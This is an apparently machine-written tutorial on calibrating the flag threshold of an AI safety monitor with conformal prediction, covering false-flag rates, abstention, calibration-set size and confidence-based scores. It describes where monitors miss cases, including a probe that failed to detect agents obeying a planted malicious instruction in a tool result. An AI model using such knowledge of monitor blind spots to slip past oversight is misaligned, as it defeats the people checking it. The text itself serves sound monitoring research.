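# Setting a monitor's flag threshold to a target false-positive rate, with abstention on uncertain cases

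## What a monitor decides and how its mistakes are counted

In AI safety, a monitor is a classifier that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system. It gives each case a score, which is higher the more suspicious the case looks, and a decision rule turns the score into one of three outcomes. For example, a company might use a monitor to screen every request to its chat assistant for harm. The monitor can flag a request as harmful, and the company then blocks it or follows whatever other step its policy prescribes. It can clear the request as harmless, which lets the assistant answer. Or it can abstain from judging the request, which then goes to a human reviewer or to a slower and more expensive check.

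The score and the rule can fail separately. Moving a threshold changes how many requests the screen flags, but not which of two requests has the higher score. If a chemistry student's homework scores above a request for a nerve agent, any threshold that flags the nerve agent request will also flag the homework.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for a classifier to abstain. First, a case may be ambiguous. For example, a question about which medicines are dangerous together could come from a nurse or a poisoner, and more training data will not resolve this if both use the same words. Second, a case may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data, such as a request written in a cipher. An ordinary classifier's score helps mainly with ambiguity, because the classifier learns where the boundary between harmful and harmless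 requests lies, not which kinds of request are common. A novel request can land far from that boundary, and the monitor will then classify it confidently without any basis for doing so.

"Selective emission" means issuing a verdict only when the score passes a threshold, the emission threshold, and abstaining otherwise. The name is merely descriptive. The research literature, which goes back to papers by Chow in 1957 and 1970, mostly speaks of a "reject option" or of "selective classification", the term that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted for the same thing. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) lists further names, among them "no-decision classification". For language models there is also "conformal abstention", under which *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) groups rules that withhold an answer so as to keep some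 error rate, such as the rate of hallucinations, under a stated bound. (Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set thresholds by ranking a new case among past ones.)

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe abstention with a pair of functions. A classifier $f$ produces a label for the case $x$, and the system outputs that label if a selection function $g(x)$ is 1 and answers "don't know" if it is 0. In their method, $g(x)=1$ when the confidence in the label reaches a threshold. For a monitor with a single suspicion score, low confidence means a score in the middle of the range, so the monitor needs one threshold above the middle for flagging cases and another below it for clearing them.

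### Error rates on one table

Suppose the company runs 10,000 requests through the screen and later finds out which ones were harmful. The counts below are invented but plausible for a decent monitor.

| | Flagged | Abstained | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 30 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 | 490 | 9,212 | 9,800 |
| All | 258 | 520 | 9,222 | 10,000 |

Six rates follow from these counts.

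| Rate | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate | share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | 98 / 9,800 = 1% |
| Detection rate | share of harmful cases that the monitor flags | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| False share of flags | share of flags that fall on harmless cases | 98 / 258 = 38% |
| Coverage | share of all cases that get a verdict | 9,480 / 10,000 = 94.8% |
| Abstention rate | one minus coverage | 520 / 10,000 = 5.2% |
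| Selective risk | share of verdicts that are wrong | 108 / 9,480 = 1.1% |

Statisticians know the false-flag rate as the false-positive rate, the detection rate as recall or the true-positive rate, and the false share of flags as the false discovery proportion (one minus precision).

The 490 harmless requests on which the screen abstained stay in the denominator of the false-flag rate. Without them, the rate would be 98 out of 9,310, or 1.05%, and it would change whenever the company changed how often the screen abstains, even if the screen flagged the same number of harmless requests. The 30 harmful requests on which it abstained count as not detected, although a reviewer may still catch them. The 10 harmful requests it cleared are worse mistakes because nobody will look at them again.

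Selective risk divides errors by a different denominator, the number of cases with a verdict. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error in a case that the system accepted. Selective risk usually falls as coverage falls. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured an error rate of 4.9% when their classifier labelled 96% of the test images, and 0.9% when it labelled 79%.

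For a screen against rare harm, though, selective risk can be misleading on its own. It counts the 98 false flags and the 10 harmful requests that got through equally, so the false flags dominate. A monitor that cleared every request without reading it would have a detection rate of zero, yet it would also have full coverage and a selective risk of only 2%, because only 2% of the requests are harmful.

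### What rare harm does to the flags

The 38% in the table surprises people who have just read that the false-flag rate is 1%. Both figures are right. One percent of a large group (9,800 harmless requests) is not much smaller than 80% of a small one (200 harmful requests). If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are harmful, $\alpha$ the false-flag rate and $d$ the detection rate, then over many cases

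$$\text{false share of flags}=\frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha+\pi d}.$$

If harmful requests fall to 0.1% of the 10,000 and the score and thresholds stay the same, the screen flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless requests and 8 of the 10 harmful ones. About 93% of its flags are then false, and a reviewer finds harm in roughly one of every thirteen or fourteen flagged requests. To get back to one false flag for every true one, the company would need to lower the false-flag rate to about 0.08% while still detecting 80% of harmful requests, which may not be possible with this score.

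This is often hard to see in test sets, because they contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise phishing and spam. On a test set in which 51% of the emails were unwanted, 0.8% of its flags were false. When they reduced the unwanted emails to 2% of the total and kept the same threshold, 29% of its flags were false. A slightly stricter threshold on the same scores cut the false flags from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails (95% interval for the reduction: 10 to 43), with almost no loss of detection.

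The false-flag rate also determines the reviewers' workload. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. At a false-flag rate of 1%, the analysts would review about 500 legitimate emails a day, as many as there are phishing emails in total. An increase to 1.5%, which hardly anyone would notice on a balanced test set, would raise that number to about 750.

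### Why a good ranking is not enough

Researchers usually summarise a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the detection rate against the false-flag rate as the threshold moves from the strictest setting to the loosest. The area under it has a simple meaning. If $S^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful case and $S^-$ that of a randomly chosen harmless one, then

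$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(S^+=S^-).$$

AUROC is 0.5 for pure noise and 1 for a perfect ranking. It is useful for comparing scores because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common harm is. But it averages over all pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, whereas a monitor with a 1% false-flag rate depends on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless cases, which appear in only 1% of those pairs.

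A score with a higher AUROC can detect fewer harmful requests at a given false-flag rate. In an extreme case, one score puts 2% of the harmless requests (security researchers quoting attack code, say) above every harmful request, and all the other harmless requests below. Its AUROC is 0.98, but at a 1% false-flag rate the threshold falls within that 2%, so the monitor detects no harmful requests. A second score puts 70% of the harmful requests above every harmless one and scatters the other 30% at random among the harmless. Its AUROC is 0.85, and it detects 70% of the harmful requests at the same false-flag rate.

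Real monitors can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases at a low false-positive rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In one test, an agent had just read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, and the classifier had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. One version reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a false-flag rate of at most 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. These two results are not quite comparable, because the AUROC refers to single attempts and the detection figure to cases with up to ten attempts each. The 38 cases also fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. In a second test, on high-stakes requests, a monitor that also used the text of the request had an AUROC of 0.957 and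 detected 64% at its 5% threshold. That threshold flagged only 0.7% of the harmless test cases, so some of the missed detections may be due to an overly cautious threshold rather than the score.

Gao also found that the two measures moved in opposite directions. Training a classifier to do well at low false-flag rates, instead of across the whole range, lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold set for a 10% false-flag rate, the same change raised detection from 78% to 81% and lowered the actual false-flag rate. Gao calls this result exploratory because he had already seen the test results. A version aimed at 5% made detection worse. Still, the 10% result shows that the monitor with the highest AUROC can be the wrong one to choose.

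### Two meanings of "coverage" and of "calibration"

Coverage in the table is the share of cases that get a verdict, which is how El-Yaniv and Wiener define it. In conformal prediction, where a method returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one, coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. A screen that returned both "harmful" and "harmless" every time would have perfect coverage in this sense while deciding nothing. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses both senses and links them, since a system can abstain when the set is too large to be informative. For the screen, a set that contains both labels would be a reason to abstain. From here on, "coverage" alone means the share of cases decided, and "set coverage" means the conformal property.

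"Calibration" has two meanings. A score has probability calibration if it matches the observed frequency of harm, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are harmful. Calibrating a threshold means computing it from a separate set of labelled cases, the calibration set, and the score need not be a probability. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), for instance, uses "coverage-calibration" to mean estimating the threshold that yields a desired coverage. Below, the first sense is always called "probability calibration", and a "calibrated threshold" is one computed from a calibration set.

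Neither kind of calibration makes a monitor better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If 2% of requests are harmful, giving every request a score of 0.02 achieves perfect probability calibration but cannot separate the two groups. Squaring scores between 0 and 1 usually ruins probability calibration but keeps their order, so if the threshold is squared too, the monitor flags exactly the same requests. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the conformal guarantee for calibrated thresholds holds even when the scores are random noise, though the output is then useless. If the screen used random scores with a valid 1% threshold, it would flag about 1% of harmless requests and about 1% of harmful ones.

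### Calibration data and exchangeability

Developers need three separate sets of labelled cases to build a monitor. They fit the score on training data, compute the threshold on calibration data and measure error rates on test data. A classifier tends to do better on cases it has trained on, so harmless training cases get lower scores than harmless cases will get in use. If developers reuse the training data to compute the threshold, it comes out too low and the monitor flags too many harmless cases. If they choose the threshold on the test data, the reported error rate partly reflects luck with those particular cases.

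Bista and colleagues divided their 39,935 emails into 26,202 for training, 3,742 for validation (choosing settings), 2,000 for calibration and 7,991 for testing. The calibration emails were all legitimate, because the false-flag rate is calculated only from harmless cases. They froze the score before using the calibration set, and they advise collecting a new calibration set after any change to the scorer.

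All of this carries over to new cases only if the new cases resemble the calibration cases in the right way. The usual assumption is exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ as exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$,

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\stackrel{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

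where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". Informally, every order is equally likely. The variables must then share one distribution, but they need not be independent: names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable, even though each draw affects the next.

Controlling the false-flag rate requires the harmless calibration cases and the new harmless cases to be exchangeable. Harmful cases don't affect this rate. If harmful requests fall from 2% of all requests to 0.1% and the harmless requests stay the same, the false-flag rate doesn't change, but the share of flags that are false rises sharply.

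Exchangeability holds if the company takes one month of requests that reviewers have confirmed as harmless and randomly assigns 2,000 to a calibration set and the rest to a test set, because every request has the same chance of landing in the calibration set. This doesn't ensure that next month's requests, or those from a new group of users, are exchangeable with the calibration set. Bista and colleagues tested a similar change with email. They calibrated BERT's threshold for a 1% false-flag rate on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron, then applied it to 801 legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection used for testing spam filters. The threshold flagged 2.1% of them, compared with 1.1% when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin.

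## Setting the flag threshold from harmless examples

Bista and colleagues set their 1% email thresholds with split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates call the most widely used version of the method. "Split" means that developers keep the calibration cases apart from the training cases. A company that wants its screen to flag at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless requests would follow four steps.

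1. Freeze the score. The developers finish training, choose all settings and change nothing afterwards.
2. Collect $n$ harmless cases that played no part in step 1, and score them.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $t$, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag every new case that scores strictly above $t$.

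The procedure needs no harmful cases, which are often scarce. Without them, however, it can't control the detection rate, which depends on how high the score ranks harmful requests. Clearing requests requires a second threshold.

As a small example, suppose the company has 19 harmless requests and accepts a false-flag rate of 10%. In order, their scores are

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.61, 0.83.

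Here $k=\lceil 20\times 0.9\rceil=18$, and the 18th smallest score is 0.61. The screen therefore flags a new request that scores 0.70 but not one that scores 0.55 or exactly 0.61.

### Why the bound holds

Suppose we add one new harmless request to the 19 calibration requests and sort all 20 scores from lowest to highest. If the requests are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to land in each of the 20 positions. It exceeds the 18th smallest calibration score only if it lands in position 19 or 20, which has probability 2/20, or 10%.

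The general proof is the same. A new harmless case scores above the $k$-th smallest of $n$ calibration scores only if it lands in one of the top $n+1-k$ positions out of $n+1$, so

$$\Pr(S_{\text{new}}>t)=\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. Rounding up adds less than one to $k$, so the probability is also greater than $\alpha-1/(n+1)$. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the threshold can't be too strict by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average.

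The $n+1$ in the formula matters with small samples. Suppose the company had 20 harmless requests instead of 19. A developer might choose the lowest threshold that flags at most 10% of them, which leaves two scores above it. A new harmless request would then score above the threshold with probability 3/21, or 14%. The conformal rule leaves only one score above the threshold, which reduces the probability to 2/21, or 9.5%.

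The proof holds for any model and any distribution of scores. It also applies to limiting the miss rate, with the threshold set from positive examples instead. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, calibrated the threshold on images of fire and smoke alone to limit the share of fires that a camera system misses. At a threshold of 0.5, before calibration, one detector missed 17.3% of these images and another missed 8.4%. With thresholds calibrated for a 5% miss rate, both detectors missed between 4.8% and 4.9% on average over 200 random splits of the data.

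Calibration gave the two detectors the same miss rate, but it didn't make either better at recognising fire. When Sandireddy lowered the target miss rate to 1%, the share of harmless images that set off an alarm rose to between 7% and 22%, depending on the detector and the scoring rule. Some of the missed images scored zero because the detector found nothing in them, and a threshold low enough to catch them would set off an alarm for every image.

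### The same rule as a p-value

An equivalent way to apply the rule is to give each new case a conformal p-value. For a case with score $s$ and calibration scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$,

$$p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:S_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as $s$. The monitor flags the case if $p\le\alpha$. In the example with 19 requests, only one calibration score (0.83) is at least 0.70, so a new request with a score of 0.70 has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10, and the screen flags it. For a score of 0.55 the p-value is 3/20 = 0.15, and the screen doesn't.

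The two rules always agree. A score above $t$ has at most $n-k$ calibration scores at or above it, so its p-value is at most $(n-k+1)/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\alpha$. A score at or below $t$ has at least $n-k+1$ calibration scores at or above it, so its p-value is at least $(n-k+2)/(n+1)$, which is more than $\alpha$ because $k$ is less than $(n+1)(1-\alpha)+1$.

A p-value is not the probability that a case is harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then on average about 50 harmless requests and at most one harmful request in every thousand have p-values of 0.05 or less.

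P-values let a company attach several responses to one score. Bista and colleagues send an email to an analyst if its p-value is at most 0.10, to a specialist if it is at most 0.01, and block it automatically if it is at most 0.005. Under exchangeability, each threshold also limits the share of legitimate emails that receive that response or a more severe one. With $n$ calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a very strict tier requires a large calibration set.

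### On average, or for this calibration set

The proof averages over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. But a company usually draws one calibration set and uses the resulting threshold for weeks. If its 999 harmless requests happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low, and the screen will flag more than 1% of harmless requests until the company changes the threshold.

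Conformal methods use only the ranks of the scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that, if there are no ties, one can therefore treat the scores as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the calibration cases are also independent draws, the true false-flag rate above the $r$-th largest of $n$ calibration scores varies according to a Beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $n+1-r$.

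For $n=999$ and $\alpha=1\%$, the rule uses $k=\lceil 1000\times 0.99\rceil=990$. The 990th smallest of 999 scores is the 10th largest, so the true false-flag rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its mean equals the 1% target, and its standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points. Nine calibrations in ten give a rate between 0.54% and 1.57%.

To find out how often the rate exceeds 1%, consider the highest-scoring 1% of all harmless requests. The threshold is too low if at most nine of the 999 calibration requests come from this group, because the 10th largest score then lies below it. The number that come from this group follows a binomial distribution, so

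$$\Pr(\text{rate}>1\%)=\sum_{i=0}^{9}\binom{999}{i}\,0.01^{i}\;0.99^{999-i}\approx 0.459.$$

About 46% of calibrations therefore exceed the target, even though the average is exactly right. The company can lower this probability by using a higher calibration score as the threshold:

| Threshold | Average false-flag rate | Probability that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10th largest score | 1.0% | 45.9% |
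| 9th largest | 0.9% | 33.3% |
| 8th largest | 0.8% | 22.0% |
| 7th largest | 0.7% | 13.0% |
| 6th largest | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 5th largest | 0.5% | 2.9% |

If the company accepts a 5% probability of an unlucky calibration set, it should use the 5th largest score, since the 6th largest would make that probability slightly higher than 5%. The accepted probability is usually written $\delta$. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) formalised the guarantee for conformal prediction that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with probability at least $1-\delta$.

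Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned the same calculation into what they call an umbrella algorithm, because it works with any classifier that produces a score. ("Neyman–Pearson" refers to the statistical tradition of limiting one kind of error first and then minimising the other.) For each rank $k$, counting from the lowest harmless score, the algorithm computes

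$$v(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

and sets the threshold at the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)\le\delta$. The false-flag rate then exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$. With 999 cases, $\alpha=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, the algorithm chooses $k=995$, the 5th largest score.

Tong and colleagues motivate the umbrella algorithm with a simulation of 1,000 data sets, each containing 1,000 cases, on average half of them harmless. In each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless cases. The true false-flag rate exceeded 5% in about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept the rate below 5% in at least 95% of the data sets. An ordinary conformal threshold would have exceeded 5% nearly as often as the first two methods, because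 it controls only the average rate across data sets.

With the stricter guarantee, the monitor catches fewer harmful cases. In the simulation by Tong and colleagues, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless cases and 2 for harmful ones. Under these distributions, a threshold with a false-flag rate of 1% detects 37% of harmful cases, and one with a rate of 0.5% detects 28%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) reports the same kind of loss in simulations with p-values that are valid for a given calibration set.

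More calibration data narrows the gap between the two rules. With 9,999 harmless cases instead of 999, the high-probability rule uses the 84th largest score and the average rule uses the 100th. This raises the high-probability rule's average false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.84%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes, but their example has a 10% error rate, for which the true rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. A company that wants the same relative precision at a 1% false-flag rate needs about 11,000 cases.

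I would be misleading to treat one guarantee as right and the other as wrong.

The average guarantee suits a company that recalibrates often and can tolerate an occasional month above the target rate, because the high and low months average out. If a company will keep one threshold for a long time, or has promised its users a maximum rate, the high-probability guarantee is a better fit. But $\delta$ applies to each calibration separately. A company that drew a new set of 999 requests every month and always set the threshold at the 5th largest score would have about a 30% chance of exceeding a 1% false-positive rate in at least one month of the year.

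As Gao notes, the high-probability guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability, because the binomial calculation treats the calibration cases as independent draws. Suppose the 999 harmless requests are really 111 requests, each worded in nine ways. The nine versions will have similar scores, so the calibration set contains much less information than 999 separate requests, and the true false-flag rate will vary more than the Beta distribution implies. The company should keep one version of each request and calibrate with $n=111$.

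### How many harmless cases the company needs

With too few harmless cases, step 3 asks for a score that doesn't exist. If $n=50$ and $\alpha=1\%$, for instance, $k=\lceil 51\times 0.99\rceil=51$, but there are only 50 scores. For $k$ to be at most $n$, $\alpha(n+1)$ must be at least 1, so the average guarantee requires

$$n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

A 1% false-positive rate requires at least 99 harmless cases. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest harmless score, so a single odd request can determine it.

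For the high-probability guarantee, the strictest threshold available is again the highest harmless score. It is too low if none of the $n$ calibration cases comes from the top share $\alpha$ of harmless scores, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. This probability must be at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because $\log(1-\alpha)$ is negative, gives

$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

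For $\alpha=\delta=5\%$, the right-hand side is $2.996/0.0513=58.4$, so the company needs 59 cases. For $\alpha=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, it is $2.996/0.01005=298.1$, so it needs 299.

| Target false-flag rate | Minimum, on average | Minimum, with $\delta=5\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Tong and colleagues give the same formula and figure of 59, but they swap the results of two other examples. The formula gives 29 cases for $\alpha=10\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, and 45 for $\alpha=5\%$ and $\delta=10\%$.

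When harm is rarer, setting the threshold takes more harmless cases. In the earlier example where 0.1% of requests were harmful, the company needed a false-flag rate of about 0.08% to get one false flag for every true one. It would need at least 1,249 harmless cases to set a threshold that meets this rate on average, and 3,744 to meet it with 95% confidence.

A company with fewer cases than the minimum can collect more, or it can accept a higher $\alpha$ or $\delta$, as Tong and colleagues advise. It should choose before looking at the test results. Without more cases or a higher $\alpha$ or $\delta$, the only threshold with the guarantee is infinity, which means flagging nothing and passing suspicious cases on.

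Gao ran into this problem with ST-WebAgentBench, a test of agents that operate websites. He had 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, but guaranteeing a false-flag rate of 10% with $\delta=5\%$ requires 29. His monitor therefore abstained, and he did not report the resulting false-flag rate of zero as a success. The 23 cases would have been enough for the average guarantee, even at a 5% rate, but that guarantee is weaker than the one he set out to make.

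Randomisation can also keep the false-flag rate at 1% on average with only 50 harmless cases. A new harmless request outscores all 50 with probability 1/51, or about 2%, so the screen would flag such requests with probability 0.51. But it would then let through about half of the most blatantly harmful requests, which is rarely sensible for a monitor.

### Conformal risk control and upper confidence bounds

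So far every false flag has counted the same. A company may prefer to give each false flag a weight, which statisticians call a loss, such as 1 for wrongly flagging an emergency doctor and 0.2 for a hobbyist, and to limit the average loss per harmless request. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the conformal method to losses like these.

Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration case $i$ if the threshold is $\lambda$. The loss must never rise as the threshold becomes stricter, and it must never exceed some maximum $B$. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the $n$ calibration cases, conformal risk control uses the threshold

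$$\hat\lambda=\inf\left\{\lambda:\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\},$$

where "inf" here means the lowest threshold that meets the condition. The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new case is at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha.$$

The term $B/(n+1)$ accounts for the new case, whose loss the company doesn't know yet, by setting that loss to its maximum, $B$. If the loss is 1 for a false flag and 0 otherwise, the condition becomes $(\#\{S_i>\lambda\}+1)/(n+1)\le\alpha$. The lowest threshold that meets it is the $k$-th smallest score from step 3, so split conformal prediction is a special case of this method.

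Like split conformal prediction, this method controls only the average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it with 1,000 calibration images to set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, and therefore many splits exceeded 10%.

The loss must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this requirement the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target. A company that would rather limit the false share of flags than the false-flag rate may have a loss that breaks the requirement. If security researchers' harmless requests have the highest scores, for example, a stricter threshold removes the true flags first, and the false share of flags rises. One repair is to replace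 each loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one, but this works well only if the loss was already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that leaving out one case hardly changes the result, and that monotone losses are just one way to get it.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, provide the high-probability counterpart. For each threshold, they compute an upper confidence bound $\hat R^{+}(\lambda)$, a number that the true risk $R(\lambda)$ exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. They then choose

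$$\hat\lambda=\inf\left\{\lambda:\hat R^{+}(\lambda')<\alpha\ \text{ for all }\lambda'\ge\lambda\right\},$$

which guarantees that

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The choice of bound matters a lot at low false-flag rates. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed rate. With 999 cases and $\delta=5\%$, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so no finite threshold qualifies for a 1% target, even one that flags none of the calibration cases. The company would need almost 15,000 harmless cases for any threshold to qualify.

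For losses that are either 0 or 1, such as false flags, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound instead. This bound is 0.91% if a threshold flags 4 of the 999 harmless cases and 1.05% if it flags 5. The company can therefore leave four scores above the threshold, so the threshold is again the 5th largest score. For false flags, the umbrella algorithm and the upper-confidence-bound method with the exact binomial bound are the same procedure.

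*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on monitors that check a language model's output as it is generated. In one experiment, the monitor had to detect when a model was going wrong on a maths problem. Both methods kept false alarms within their respective guarantees, and conformal risk control detected more of the wrong solutions. Some of that difference was avoidable, because the paper used the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is looser than the exact binomial bound for false alarms. With 999 cases and a 1% target, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound would set the threshold at the 4th largest score, while the exact bound would set it at the 5th.

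A second experiment by Schirmer and colleagues illustrates how much detection depends on the score. With the same calibration methods, the monitors detected nearly all harmful outputs in a data set that the underlying classifier had been specially trained for. They detected less than 80% when they used a general-purpose safety classifier on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. False alarms stayed under control in both cases.

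### Why rescaling the scores gives no such bound

Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression limits a classifier's false-flag rate, though developers often try to fix its scores with probability calibration methods like these. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on validation data, before converting them to probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

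Calibrating a score's probabilities doesn't determine the false-flag rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the screen flags. If the score is perfectly calibrated and the screen flags every request that scores at least 0.99, then on average at most 1% of the flagged requests will be harmless, but the share of all harmless requests that are flagged need not be 1%.

The other reason is that someone still has to choose a threshold. Temperature scaling, like squaring the scores, only relabels the possible thresholds. If developers choose one by looking at the error rate on validation data, they make no allowance for chance variation in the sample. Bista and colleagues tried this with BERT and a 1% target. Temperature scaling left the false-flag rate on the test emails at 0.8%, and isotonic regression raised it to 1.3%. The conformal threshold, which is the slightly stricter one mentioned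 earlier, lowered it to 0.6%. These differences are small, and one test set can't establish or refute a guarantee, but only the conformal threshold had a bound before the test.

That bound still holds if the scores are rescaled before step 1 ends. If a company applied temperature scaling, froze the result and then calibrated the threshold on fresh harmless cases, the screen would flag the same requests as it would without the scaling. Isotonic regression can change which requests are flagged, because each step of its function gives many different scores the same value.

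### What happens when scores are equal

The rule still holds when scores are tied. If we break every tie at random, the new harmless case is still equally likely to land in each of the $n+1$ positions. A case that scores strictly above the $k$-th smallest calibration score lands above position $k$ however the ties are broken, so the probability of a false flag is still at most $\alpha$, though it may be much lower. The Beta distribution also becomes an upper bound on the false-flag rate instead of an exact description of it.

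Suppose that 5 of the 999 harmless requests score 1.0, another 30 score 0.9, and the rest score lower. The 10th largest score is 0.9, so the screen flags only requests that score 1.0, and its false-flag rate will be around 0.5% instead of 1%. It can't flag only some of the requests that score 0.9, and each of them has a p-value of 36/1,000, far above the 1% target. Under the high-probability rule with $\delta=5\%$, the threshold is the 5th largest score, 1.0, so the screen flags nothing because no request scores higher.

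This is why step 4 flags only requests whose scores are strictly above the threshold. If the screen also flagged requests whose scores equal the threshold, it would flag about 3.5% of harmless requests in this example. Gao found that his code originally got this comparison wrong, but fixing it changed none of his test decisions because no test score equalled a threshold.

Random tie-breaking would bring the average rate back up to 1%, but Bista and colleagues point out that the monitor could then treat the same input differently at different times. A score with more distinct values is a better remedy. The problem is most serious for language models that state their confidence as a number, since they tend to use only a few round ones.

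## Why a model's stated confidence makes a poor score

The easiest way to build a monitor is to send each request to a language model with a question such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that this request is harmful?" and use the reply as the score. This needs no training data or access to the model's internals, so it works even if the company can only reach the model through a provider's API. The company can also ask the model for a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, and have the monitor abstain when the confidence is low.

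Stated confidence tends to be inflated, with models giving high confidence far more often than they are right. It also tends to be coarse, because models use only a few round values. And it often ranks cases weakly, so harmful requests or wrong verdicts are hard to separate from the rest. A conformal threshold makes the inflation harmless, but it can't fix the coarseness or the weak ranking.

### What a threshold repairs

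Suppose the model gives a score of 70 or more to a third of all harmless requests. If the company flagged everything above 50, its reviewers would get more requests than they could handle. The conformal rule uses only the order of the scores, so it sets the threshold at a score that about 1% of harmless requests exceed, which might be 96. The scores are still not probabilities, so a score of 97 does not mean a 97% chance of harm.

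Setting the threshold to a target false-positive rate corrects for inflated scores only if the inflation preserves the order of the cases. It doesn't help if the model exaggerates the danger of security researchers' requests more than the danger of other people's requests.

A model that states its confidence in only a few distinct values leaves few places to set the threshold, as the earlier example of tied scores showed. With eleven values, there are at most twelve possible rules, from flagging everything to flagging nothing. If the closest rule that stays under the target false-positive rate falls well below it, the monitor misses every harmful request that scores exactly at the threshold.

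If a score ranks cases poorly, a threshold can meet its target false-positive rate and still catch few harmful cases. For example, suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.70, and the scores of harmful and harmless cases are both normally distributed with the same spread. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor would detect about 6% of harmful cases.

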